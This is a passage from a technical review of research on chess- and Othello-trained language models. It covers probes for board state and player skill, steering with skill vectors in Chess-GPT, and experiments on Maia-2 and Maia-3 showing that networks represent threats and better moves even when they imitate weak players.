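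Skill inference is a poor explanation for illegal moves. But random openings also lead to unusual positions, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the history as Carlini's did. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct also seems more robust, since it almost never made an illegal move after the ten random moves in *Debunking the Chessboard*. It can therefore track the board through a short strange opening, but the invented history of a middlegame puzzle is usually longer, and the errors Balogh and Jelasity measured increased with length. Both of Carlini's explanations may be partly right.

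### Ratings, names and other text around the moves

If the model imitates the players that the text suggests, lower ratings in the headers should make it play worse. Carlini remarked that the high ratings mattered "not that much" but had not tested this systematically. Acher's trial does not settle the question, because both of its sets of headers described grandmasters.

Siu and Istead tested how the header affects GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's predictions of human moves. They gave the model unfinished games between people and counted how often its most probable move was the one the person had played. One header named Carlsen and Kasparov, rated 2,900 and 2,800. The second replaced the names with question marks and gave the players' real ratings and the time limits. On 127,852 positions from rapid games, the second header raised the share of matching moves from 52.5% to 53.7%. In a smaller set,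 the share for players rated 900 to 1,100 rose from 43.4% to 44.6%.

The header therefore changes some of the model's moves and makes them slightly closer to the actual players' moves. Conditional imitation predicts this, whereas a model that looked for the best move would not need the ratings. However, the names, ratings and time limits all changed together, and the researchers measured agreement with human moves rather than playing strength. The gain also disappeared on tournament games (55.3% agreement with the grandmaster header and 55.1% with the real ratings), perhaps because those players were already closer to grandmasters.

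Changing the rating in the header from 2,900 to 1,000 gained only about one point, but beginners' moves are hard to predict. Allie, a model trained in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) to play like people of a given rating, matched 46.6% of the moves in the same set. The correct header thus closed about a third of the gap between GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Allie.

*ChessGPT* (2023) varied the ratings more directly, in a language model trained on both chess games and text about chess. The paper scored the model's moves by how often such moves had won in real games, on a scale where random play gets about 50. The model scored 59.4 when the prompt gave ratings of 700 to 1,000 and 59.8 when it gave ratings of 2,700 to 3,000, each with an uncertainty of about one point. The paper suggests that the model had learned an average way of playing and made little use of the ratings.

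This is evidence against the idea that such models always play at the level the text suggests, but it is weak evidence that they want to win. A model can imitate the average player without using the ratings in the header. Ratings written as text are also hard to learn from. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* notes that there are few games for each exact rating, and that separate symbols for the ratings don't show that 1,500 is closer to 1,505 than to 2,000. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may also have been trained on few games below 1,800, if its data was filtered like GPT-4's.

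Siu and Istead's own system, UniMaia, was trained on games at many levels, with the ratings described in words. Its move probabilities shift gradually as the stated rating changes, but when that rating is far below any in the training data, the system drifts back towards stronger play. Siu and Istead attribute this to the strong chess network inside the system, which they left unchanged during training.

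Other text in the prompt can matter much more than a rating. *ChessGPT* tested its untuned model on positions with a checkmate in one move. The model found 26.5% of the checkmates when given only the game record, and 71.4% with an added sentence stating that White or Black could checkmate in one. Part of the gain might have come from better-formatted answers, but a multiple-choice score also rose, from 13.6% to 66.1%. The added sentence made little difference to the chat-tuned version, which found 59.4% of the checkmates without it and 56.8% with it.

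The untuned model could therefore find many winning moves that it did not play when continuing the record. This fits imitation well, since announcing a checkmate makes checkmate the likely continuation. A person trying to win would also benefit from the announcement, but would normally look for checkmate without it.

None of these studies varies the result in the header while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Carlini's published prompt lists a draw and Acher's lists a win for White, while Siu and Istead used a version from Carlini's code that omits the result. The models of Noever and colleagues would have suited this test because their training records began with the result and had no headers for names, dates or places. A researcher could give such a model the same moves after "1-0" and after "0-1" and compare how well it plays White's next moves.

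### Opponents who play badly

If an opponent moves at random, the model may infer that both players are terrible, in which case it should play terribly too. Users of the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether this would happen.

Two users disagreed about whether a language model would have learned to answer random moves with strong ones. One argued that a model would learn this from games in which a competent program or person easily beat a random mover, and that the training text probably included such games because programmers often use random play as a first opponent. The other had never seen a record of random play and pointed to OpenAI's filter on players' ratings. The first user then found a Reddit post in which a person had beaten a random mover, but found no examples from hobby programmers and conceded that such records might be rare.

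The disagreement is about the training data. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 games in which Black moves at random. If White also moves at random in 900 of them, the best prediction after a few senseless moves by Black is that White will play senselessly too. If White is instead a strong player in those 900 games, the best prediction is that White will win quickly. In both cases, Black's moves are the same and the model is imitating the games it was trained on.

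OpenAI's filter would remove both kinds of game, so it does not clearly support the first user. The closest examples left would be games where a good player blunders and the opponent usually takes advantage. A model trained on these games could learn to punish bad moves without seeing a random player.

In Acher's trial, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct showed no sign of collapse against the random mover. It won nearly all the games it completed legally, and those games lasted about 14 moves on average. In 13 of the 16 games with an illegal move, its only error was promoting a pawn without naming the new piece, which suggests that it was usually far ahead.

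These results rule out terrible play but not a moderate decline. GPT-4, with a rating almost 400 points lower, scored 58.5 out of 59 against the same opponent in the games it completed legally. A model could therefore become several hundred points weaker and still beat a random mover. Acher's headers also presented both players as grandmasters, which would make the model less likely to infer that they were weak. A more sensitive test would use neutral headers and have Stockfish evaluate the model's moves in the same positions, reached once against a random mover and once against a good player.

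Reports that models play worse after unusual openings are anecdotal. A commenter on *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, with a self-estimated rating in the 1900s, lost more games than they won against the model when playing normally. They then chose an unconventional but solid opening and kept the position closed, with few open lines for the pieces. In that game, the model seemed no stronger than the chat-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. It may have inferred that its opponent was weaker or lost track of the board, but closed positions may also just be harder for it. People also tend to play worse in unfamiliar positions.

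## Chess-GPT: reading and changing a model's estimate of player skill

Researchers outside OpenAI can't inspect the activations of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, so they can only vary its prompts and watch its moves. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead trained small chess models and searched their activations for an estimate of the players' skill. The methods came from research on the board game Othello, where a language model had learned to track the state of the board from games in which the moves were not chosen to win.

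### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own color, and the enclosed discs then change color. The game record lists only the squares where players placed discs, so a reader has to work out every change of color since the start to know which moves are legal.

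Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million such records. A program generated these games by picking legal moves at random. On new games, the model's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this. When the researchers left out every training game that began with one particular move, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

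The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square held a black piece, a white piece or nothing. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer, which can detect more complicated patterns, got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe was enough if it classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This probe reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes that classified discs as black or white never got above 75%.

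To test whether the network uses this information, both teams also edited the activations. Li and colleagues kept the input moves the same and adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different color for one square. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of mismatches fell from 2.68 to 0.12, and the edits worked just as well for boards that cannot arise in a legal game. Nanda and colleagues reduced the average to 0.10 simply by adding a vector to the activations at each layer.

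Othello-GPT's training games had no strong or weak players to imitate, and nobody in them was trying to win. The model still learned to track the board, because the legal moves depend on it. A chess model's knowledge of the board is therefore not evidence that the model is trying to win.

### An invented player type

*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, a University of Chicago project by Baldwin, added something like a playing style to the random games. Each game had a favored corner, and the program chose the legal move closest to it 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. The corner wasn't recorded, so a model could infer it only from the moves.

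The model found the correct corner. In Baldwin's example, its predictions leaned towards that corner within the first three moves. This is the same kind of inference as estimating a chess player's skill from the game so far. It improved the model's predictions, and the model had no goal beyond prediction.

Reading the player type from the activations was harder than the 99% accuracy of a linear probe suggests. A probe on a model trained without player types still identified the favored corner with 93% accuracy. Discs accumulate in that corner, so a network that tracks only the board already has most of the information needed to identify it.

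Steering only partly worked. Baldwin could make the move nearest a new corner the most probable, but the previous top move remained more probable than the other legal moves, and no setting fully reversed the preference to the opposite corner. The steering vector also distorted the network's representation of the board, which recovered over the following layers. Either the network or the probe did not separate the player's type from the position of the discs.

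### Is the board representation a world model?

Researchers disagree about whether such networks have a world model, an internal model of the board and its rules that they use to make predictions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account, in which the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to compute the legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. Othello-GPT is also used in philosophy as an example of an internal model, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026).

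The two-step account does not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues found that from the middle of the game onward, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to find legal moves.

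Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether networks trained on Othello rely on the board position when they learn a new task. They randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to each position, trained the network further on a small set of examples and tested it on other games. A network that relies on the position should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same position. A transformer (the type of network used in GPT models) trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 for this consistency, and a transformer with no earlier Othello training scored 0.71.

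Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to write out the whole board. The networks often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently kept only as much of the board as was needed to find legal moves.

Training on random Othello games rewards a model for little beyond knowing which moves are legal. Human chess players choose among the legal moves based on such things as whether their queen is under attack, so a model trained to predict their moves should need a fuller representation of the board than the Othello model.

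The evidence from chess is mixed too. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess models, some on the same Lichess games that Karvonen used, and found that each of them broke the rules in at least one legal game. They also found little connection between the board probes and the models' moves. In one test, an opponent chose moves to make the probe's reading of the board as inaccurate as possible. A model trained on Lichess games then made illegal moves, and only 19% of them would have been legal on the board that the probe read.

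However, these probes read only the last layer. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) describes a 12-layer chess model in which edits to the model's representation of the board worked best in layers 3 to 7 and less well after that. By the last layer, a network may have already used this representation to choose its move, so a probe there could be accurate even if what it reads no longer affects the choice.

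In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested a chess network with 270 million parameters in situations very different from its training games. The network consistently chose legal moves.

The successful edits are strong evidence that these networks use a representation of the board. Whether to call it a world model depends largely on how reliable a world model has to be in unfamiliar games. Reliability in unfamiliar games matters for Karvonen's main experiment, which started games with random moves.

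### Training Chess-GPT

Li and colleagues had also trained a version of Othello-GPT on human championship games, with poorer results. Its most probable move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Karvonen suspected that the training set of about 140,000 games was too small and turned to chess, where far more games are available.

Karvonen trained two models, known as Chess-GPT, on 16 million Lichess games. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. They process one character at a time. Their game records start with the moves, so the models can estimate the players' skill only from their moves. Training the larger model took 38 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

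The larger model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time and the smaller model's 99.6%. Against Stockfish at level 0, which Karvonen rated at about 1,300, the larger model scored 64% and the smaller one 46%. A score of 64% corresponds to a rating of about 1,400 by the usual formula. The models can read only 1,023 characters, so Karvonen stopped long games after 90 turns and gave the win to any side that Stockfish evaluated as ahead by more than a pawn. In a sample of 100 games, every game differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so the model was not replaying games it had memorized.

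Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger model, or about one wrong square in every four boards. In an untrained network, they classified 74.7% correctly. As in Othello-GPT, the probes worked when pieces were labeled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent.

Karvonen then tested in 5,000 positions whether the model uses this representation. For example, if the model's most probable move was a pawn from c2 to c3, Karvonen took that pawn off the board and subtracted the probe's vector for "my pawn on c2" from the model's activations, but left the game record unchanged. Karvonen then sampled five moves from the model at temperature 1 and checked whether they were legal on the board without the pawn.

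The edit raised the share of legal moves from 40.5% to 92.0%, and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the smaller model. Without the edit, moves were illegal mostly because the model kept moving the missing pawn. The edits were crude, since removing one pawn also made the probes' readings of the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen searched for the best edit strength for each position, about 98% of moves were legal.

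*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* reports a similar result for its own model, trained on 94 million games. Removing a piece from the activations raised the total probability of legal moves on the altered board from 41.0% to 88.8%. A random vector of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

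The same study compared the network's activations for games that reached the same position through different moves. These were more similar than the activations for unrelated positions, especially in the deeper layers. But they were not identical, so the network could still carry information about how the players had reached the position, including how well they had played.

### The skill probe

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35, after many moves had been played. The probe was off by 150 points on average, while a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. Most games in the data had ratings between 1,550 and 1,900, so a guess near the middle of that range is usually close.

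Karvonen then had the probe distinguish players below 1,550 from players above 2,050, leaving out everyone in between.

| Model | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, 50 million parameters | 90.5% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, 25 million parameters | 88.6% | 70.2% |

The baseline matters because a probe on an untrained network does much better than a coin toss, even though the network can't estimate skill. The network's activations depend on the text even before training, and the probe learns from labeled games, so it can use simple clues in the text or favor whichever group is more common. What the network learned about chess accounts for only 21 of the roughly 40 percentage points by which the larger model's result exceeds a coin toss.

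Baldwin's experiment suggests a stricter baseline than Karvonen's untrained networks. Those networks do not track the board, but the trained ones do, and the board at turn 30 may reveal a lot about the players. For example, one player might have left a rook where the opponent could take it. A probe could learn to infer skill from such positions even if the network never estimates it. A chess model trained on random legal games, like some of Balogh and Jelasity's, would be a better baseline because it would have learned about the board but had no reason to learn about skill.

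The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, while the board probes did best at layer 12 of 16 in the larger model and layer 6 of 8 in the smaller one. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating the players' skill, and that this estimate then influences which move it selects. If so, changing the estimate should change how well the model plays.

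### The skill vector

To change the estimate, Karvonen averaged the network's activations over 2,000 games by strong players, again between turns 25 and 35, and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The result for each layer is a skill vector, v, with 512 numbers. Steering adds it to the layer's activations, x, at every character of the game:

x' = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the steering. A positive α pushes the activations towards those typical of strong players' games, and a negative α towards those typical of weak players' games. If α is too large, the model outputs random characters, so Karvonen used only settings at which more than 98% of moves remained legal.

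Each version of the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish at level 0 from the normal starting position and another 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves. These were the scores:

| Model and start | No steering | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million, after random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
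| 25 million, after random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The larger model's 69.6% without steering is higher than its earlier 64% because Karvonen now limited Stockfish by the number of positions it could search instead of by time.

Subtracting the vector made both models much weaker. The larger model's fall from 69.6% to 11.9% corresponds to about 490 rating points. We would expect this if the vector represents skill, but almost any large disturbance can make a model play worse. A random vector of the same length, like the one in the board-editing study, would be a useful control.

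Improvements are harder to explain this way, because random damage rarely makes a model play better. The larger model improved little in games from the normal starting position, but in games that began with random moves, its score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%.

### Strength that the model withheld

The random moves alone had lowered the larger model's score from 69.6% to 16.7%. The model may have learned only familiar patterns, but *Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model*, a blog post by Karvonen, offers another explanation. A game that begins with 20 random moves is probably not between strong players, so a good predictor should expect more weak moves, and the model had not been trained to play well regardless of the game so far.

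To check this, Karvonen applied the skill probe to 4,000 games with random starts. It classified 99.4% of them as games by weak players. This result is modest evidence by itself, because the probe was trained on ordinary games and had only two possible outputs, so it might have classified these games as weak just because they were strange.

Steering adds far stronger evidence that the network still had much of the playing strength it seemed to lose after random moves. The skill vector is the same in every position, so it contains no information about where the pieces stand or which move is good. The network must already have been able to find the better moves it played when the vector was added.

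The two models' scores also suggest that after random moves the networks were imitating weak players, not simply confused. From normal starts, the larger model scored 20 percentage points more than the smaller one, but after random moves the gap was only one point. Two models imitating the same kind of weak player should play about equally badly, while a larger model that was simply confused would be expected to keep some of its advantage. Adding the skill vector widened the gap to 12 points.

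The random positions themselves probably don't explain the low scores. They often favor one side heavily, which makes skill matter less, but that would pull scores towards 50%, and these fell far below it. In a check Karvonen ran with two levels of Stockfish, level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from normal starts and after 20 random moves.

This is better evidence for conditional imitation than anything available for GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, including Carlini's finding that it failed puzzles when he gave the same positions absurd histories. Chess-GPT played worse moves after a history typical of weak players, even though it could have played better ones. A model trying to win would have played as well as it could.

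*Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* says the steered model may do better when it is "trying" to win instead of copying a weak player. The experiment does not support that contrast, because steering may only have switched the model from imitating a weak player to imitating a stronger one.

### The strength that steering did not restore

Steering recovered about half of the score that the larger model had lost. Adding one fixed vector is a crude way to change a network, and Karvonen leaves open whether a better method could have recovered the rest or whether the model lacked the skill.

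Chess-GPT probably lacked some of the ability needed to play well after random openings. *Chess-World-Model* tested networks trained to report the complete position after every move. The largest, with roughly 35 to 43 million parameters, got at least 99.95% of positions completely right in human games, but only 96.6% to 99.0% in random games of the same length, depending on the type of network. Chess-GPT is a similar size but learned to track the board only as a by-product of predicting moves, so random openings may well cause it more errors. If a network represents a piece on the wrong square, making it imitate a grandmaster will not help much.

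The vector may instead have helped for reasons unrelated to skill. Strong players' games also lead to different positions from weak players' games, with fewer unprotected pieces, for example. The average activations reflect those differences, so the vector may partly push the network towards representations of tidier positions, where its calculations work better. Baldwin's steering vector had this kind of side effect on the board. Comparing the accuracy of the board probes with and without the skill vector would help test this explanation.

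The vector might also have shifted probability from unlikely moves to the most likely one. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, and the ChessFormer models show that this alone can make a model that imitates players stronger. Steering the model at a temperature near 0 could test this explanation, because only changes to the most probable move would then affect play.

### Normal starts and better examples

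From the normal starting position, the skill vector raised the larger model's score by only 2.7 percentage points, or about 23 rating points. With 5,000 games per setting, this gain is probably real, but Karvonen reported the best of several settings, which makes a small gain more likely to appear by chance.

Karvonen's explanation is that in an ordinary game the model is already imitating players better than itself, because the average rating in its training games was 1,690. Raising its estimate of the players' skill then changes little, because the model can't work out the moves that such players would find. Lowering the estimate has a large effect, since the model is able to play weak moves. After random moves, the estimate is so low that the model plays below its ability, so raising the estimate helps.

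This explanation fits all four rows of results, but it depends on a rough comparison between Lichess ratings and a rating based on Stockfish. If the model was actually about as strong as the average player in its data, it should have had more room to improve, and the small gain would be evidence against the idea that a single skill estimate controls how well it plays.

It also means that in normal games the experiment found little skill that the model wasn't already using. Imitating players and trying to win would look much the same in those games, because the model is already playing about as well as it can.

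Training on better games can raise the limit on a model's skill. *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen's first post on the project, describes a second dataset of 5 million games in which Stockfish, rated 3,200, played White against versions of itself rated from 1,300 to 3,200. In Karvonen's tests, a model trained only on these games was 100 to 200 rating points stronger than one trained on human games. Karvonen cautioned that the tests favored the Stockfish-trained model because the opponent was also Stockfish.

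White is always an excellent player in this model's training games, so predicting White's next move is almost the same task as finding a strong move. There is also little to infer about White's skill. The model's extra strength is therefore not a sign that it was trying harder to win.

Random starts would therefore be a useful test of the Stockfish-trained model, whose training games included no weak White players. When playing White, it should lose less strength than Chess-GPT if Chess-GPT's collapse came mainly from inferring that the players were weak, but should do no better if the collapse came mainly from losing track of the board. Karvonen expected the Stockfish-trained model to be more robust for a different reason, that a small share of its training games pitted Stockfish against random moves, but had not studied this in depth.

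Balogh and Jelasity's results are relevant to only part of the question. Against an opponent that moved at random, their model trained on Karvonen's Stockfish games made an illegal move in 14.9% of games, and their model trained on Lichess games did so in 10.7%. Training on stronger play thus did not make the model more reliable in unusual games. But their models always played Black, the side whose strength varied in the Stockfish data, and the test did not measure how good the legal moves were.

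In all these models, the estimate of skill comes from the same moves that produce the position, so the two are hard to separate. Researchers can avoid this by giving the network the players' ratings as a separate input. The chess model in *Playing Dumb* (2026) works this way, so its developers can change the rating without changing the board.

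## Maia-2: one network playing at eleven rating levels

Maia-2 predicts the moves of human players at eleven rating levels. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained it on 169 million rapid games from Lichess. Its input is the current position, without the moves that led there, and the rating bands of the player to move and the opponent. The lowest band covers players rated below 1,100 and the highest covers those at 2,000 or above, with nine bands of 100 points in between.

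Training rewarded Maia-2 for predicting the move a person had made, even if that move was a blunder, so it clearly imitates human play. If the stated rating is 1,000, a typical beginner's mistake is the correct answer. It is less clear how the network plays badly on request. It may no longer have the information it needs for a good move, or it may have it and play a bad move anyway.

### The rating as a separate input

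If only the rating changes while the board and the network's weights stay fixed, the rating must cause any change in the move. Maia-2 receives the board directly, so a strange move history can't cause errors about where the pieces stand, as it may have in Chess-GPT.

Maia-2 received players' ratings during training, so it provides no evidence on whether a network trained only on moves would learn to estimate skill.

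Maia-2 uses the players' ratings only in the later part of the network, after the first part has turned the board into a set of features. Two transformer blocks then combine these features using attention, which determines how much each feature draws on the others. Each rating band has its own learned vector, and the two players' vectors alter the attention in both blocks. An output layer, the same at every rating, converts the resulting 1,024 numbers into a score for each move.

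In games between equally rated players, Maia-2's most probable move matched the move actually played 53.3% of the time, averaged over three groups of players. The original Maia used nine separate networks for different ratings, the best of which reached 51.4%. Leela Chess Zero reached at most 44.5% and Stockfish 40.4%. Those two programs are worse at predicting human moves because they play far better chess.

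Because one network covers all ratings, its play also changes more smoothly with the rating. The probability of the correct move rose steadily from the lowest rating to the highest in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original networks. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a puzzle with a checkmate in one move, Maia-2 gave the winning move a probability of 22% at a rating of 1,100 and 45% at 1,900, and ranked it first only at 1,500 and above.

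Changing the player's rating altered Maia-2's predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in up to 6%. Maia-2 doesn't need the opponent's rating to estimate the player's strength, so the effect of the opponent's rating more likely reflects how people adapt to stronger or weaker opponents.

Tang and colleagues left out the earlier moves partly because they expected them to matter little. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues found in *Chessformer* (2026) that predictions improved substantially when the network also received the seven previous positions, though going back further brought no significant gain. Their successor model, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of moves on a set of blitz games where Maia-2 matched 52.0%. Part of that gain comes from a better network design. In November 2026, *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* reported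 a model that also receives information about the players' clocks and beats Maia-3 by 1.34 percentage points. Maia-2 is therefore no longer the most accurate model of human moves, but its short list of inputs makes it easier to experiment on.

Allie, the model from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, represents each rating as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for a weak player and one for a strong player. A player rated 1,500, for instance, gets 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one. But Allie's input also includes all the earlier moves in the game, so if the rating is changed, it may conflict with the level of skill shown in those moves.

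### Lost knowledge or unused knowledge

*Playing Dumb*, by Difan Jiao and colleagues, uses Maia-2 to compare two explanations for weak play. The first is that a low rating removes knowledge, so the network no longer represents, for example, a threat to its queen. The second is that the network represents the threat equally well at every rating, but the threat affects the move less when the rating is low.

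The researchers ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all eleven ratings, always giving both players the same rating. They looked for positions where the network chose a worse move at low ratings, switched to Stockfish's best move at some higher rating and never switched back. This gave 2.28 million candidates. They kept the 1.15 million in which the move at the lowest rating was a blunder, defined as a move that cuts the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

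These positions are the clearest cases of the effect, not a sample of ordinary chess. Tang and colleagues had found this kind of switch in about 22% of positions, and about half of the candidates in *Playing Dumb* involved a blunder, so roughly one ordinary position in nine would qualify. The selection guarantees that the unmodified network is always wrong at the lowest rating and always right at the highest, so its steep improvement with rating is not a finding in itself.

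### Reading chess facts at every rating

To measure knowledge, Jiao and colleagues used 172 yes-or-no facts about the board, which they call concepts. Of these, 128 concern single squares, such as whether the opponent attacks a piece on e5 more times than it is defended. The others cover threats to kings and queens, forks (attacks on two pieces at once), pins (pieces that cannot move without exposing their king) and features such as open files. In 93.6% of the selected positions, the better move dealt with at least one of these facts that the blunder did not.

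The researchers trained a linear probe for each concept at each rating, using equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first transformer block and 95.9% after the second. Accuracy for a typical concept varied by only about half a percentage point across the eleven ratings.

The probes also worked at ratings they had not been trained on. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the network does not store the same facts in a completely different form at each rating. The small loss in accuracy does show that the rating changes the network's activations somewhat. It must change them, because the output layer is the same at every rating and can produce a different move only if its input differs.

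Maia-2's design makes the stable accuracy less surprising. The network extracts features from the board before the rating has any effect, and each transformer block adds its results to the numbers it received instead of replacing them. A fact readable before the first block can therefore pass through both blocks even if neither uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks, warns of such "leftover" information.

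Experiments on other networks have found the same problem. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the network representing the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. Replacing them in the middle layers did change it, although probes could read little about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a more direct test in which researchers remove the information a probe has found and check whether the network's behaviour changes. Earlier work with this method found that a probe's accuracy need not match how important the information is to the network's behaviour.

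Tang and colleagues had also trained probes on Maia-2. As in *Playing Dumb*, the probes detected equally well at all ratings whether a player had two bishops or could take the opponent's queen. But they predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position more accurately at high ratings than at low ones. They also predicted it less accurately after the transformer blocks than before them, which Tang and colleagues suggest may be an adjustment for human imperfection.

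A low rating therefore leaves simple facts about the board intact but seems to remove some information about who stands better. This makes the first hypothesis harder to dismiss than it would be judging by the 172 probes alone. Those probes cover only concepts that describe the current board, not plans or the position three moves later. Weak players often see that a piece is under attack but miss what happens after they move it, and the probes could not detect that kind of gap. Jiao and colleagues propose testing multi-move planning and long-term judgment next.

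### Retraining the output layer

The researchers next tried to obtain good moves from the network's low-rating activations. They froze everything except the output layer, which has 8.2% of the network's parameters, and retrained it to give the best move at all eleven ratings. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts. For each one, they used only positions where the best move dealt with the concept and the lowest-rated blunder did not. They also tested a different method, amplifying internal features, which left the output layer unchanged. The results on new positions were as follows:

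| Stated rating | Unmodified network | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1,200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1,200–1,399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1,400–1,599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1,600–1,799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1,800–1,999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The percentages are the share of positions in which the network chose the best move. Retraining almost removed the difference between ratings. It also cut the share of blunders from 52.5% to 8.0% at ratings where the unmodified network still chose wrongly.

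A linear output layer can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, so the low-rating activations must contain much of the information needed to pick the best move in these positions. To check that the layer had not learned a special rule for low ratings, the researchers trained another version only on activations from the highest rating. This version still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, so the information is available in nearly the same form at both ends of the scale.

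However, when Jiao and colleagues applied each retrained layer to positions selected for other concepts, it did worse on average than the original layer in every band except the lowest. They take this as evidence that the network's use of knowledge is specific to each concept, and that they had not simply trained a stronger player.

It also means that each layer was trained and tested on positions whose best moves had much in common, which made those moves easier to find. For the concept that an enemy piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders, the researchers used only positions where the best move dealt with this, usually by capturing the piece. The layer could improve a great deal just by raising the score of every capture on e5, although it would still have to choose the right piece to capture with. The version trained only at the highest rating fits this explanation, because the original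 layer already chose the best move in all its training examples. Further training could do little except make it favor such moves more strongly.

This resembles the test in *ChessGPT* where a sentence announcing a checkmate helped the model find it. In both cases the model had more ability than it normally showed, but it needed a hint about what kind of move to look for. A harder test would be to train a single output layer on all the concepts together and use it on ordinary positions. If that layer also played well from low-rating activations, the hint could not be the explanation.

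Retraining the output layer also doesn't show where the network normally adjusts its play to the rating. Jiao and colleagues point out that the rating takes effect in the transformer blocks and that the output layer has no separate rating input. They changed the output layer because it was a convenient place to test whether good moves could be recovered.

### Amplifying what the network already represents

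The other method gives better evidence that the network can use the facts the probes detect, because the original output layer still determines the move. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a dictionary of 16,384. For each concept, they found the features that best indicated it and multiplied their activity by a factor of 2 to 20.

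Amplifying these features raised best-move accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4% to 42.7%. At the ratings where the unmodified network chose wrongly, the share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 48.6%. The average accuracy of the probes changed by less than one percentage point, so the amplification did not work by making the facts much easier to decode. The method multiplies existing activity, so it cannot activate a feature that is at zero.

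Random features gave only 16.3%. Karvonen's experiment with the skill vector lacked such a control, so this is an advance, but the control may be too weak. Most features in a sparse dictionary are inactive in any given position, and multiplying zero by 20 has no effect. Features that are equally active but belong to another concept would be a better comparison. The researchers also chose the number of features and the strength separately for each concept and almost every rating, and they again knew in advance which concept mattered.

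Together, the experiments are good evidence that Maia-2 often blunders at low ratings despite representing the relevant threat. They are weaker evidence that nothing else changes with rating, because even with the right features amplified, the network missed the best move in more than half of the lowest-band positions.

### More calculation at higher ratings

Experiments on Maia-3 suggest that the rating affects more than just the final choice between moves. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied a version with eight layers of 16 attention heads, which are components that carry out the attention calculation in parallel. Litman removed the output of one head at a time, at nineteen ratings from 700 to 2,500, and measured how much the score of a particular move changed.

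As the rating rose, the heads with the most effect lay deeper in the network. For forks that attacked the king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.52 to 0.88 layers, depending on the piece, even though the fork was the network's first choice at every rating in the positions Litman used. The shift also occurred for blunders, whose probability fell as the rating rose, so greater confidence in good moves does not explain it.

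For knight forks, one head in an early layer had roughly the same effect at all ratings, while the effect of two later heads grew four- to eightfold as the rating rose. At 2,500, those two heads accounted for 30% of the total. Litman suggests that the early head does general work, such as locating valuable pieces, and that the later ones make more specialized calculations about how a knight moves.

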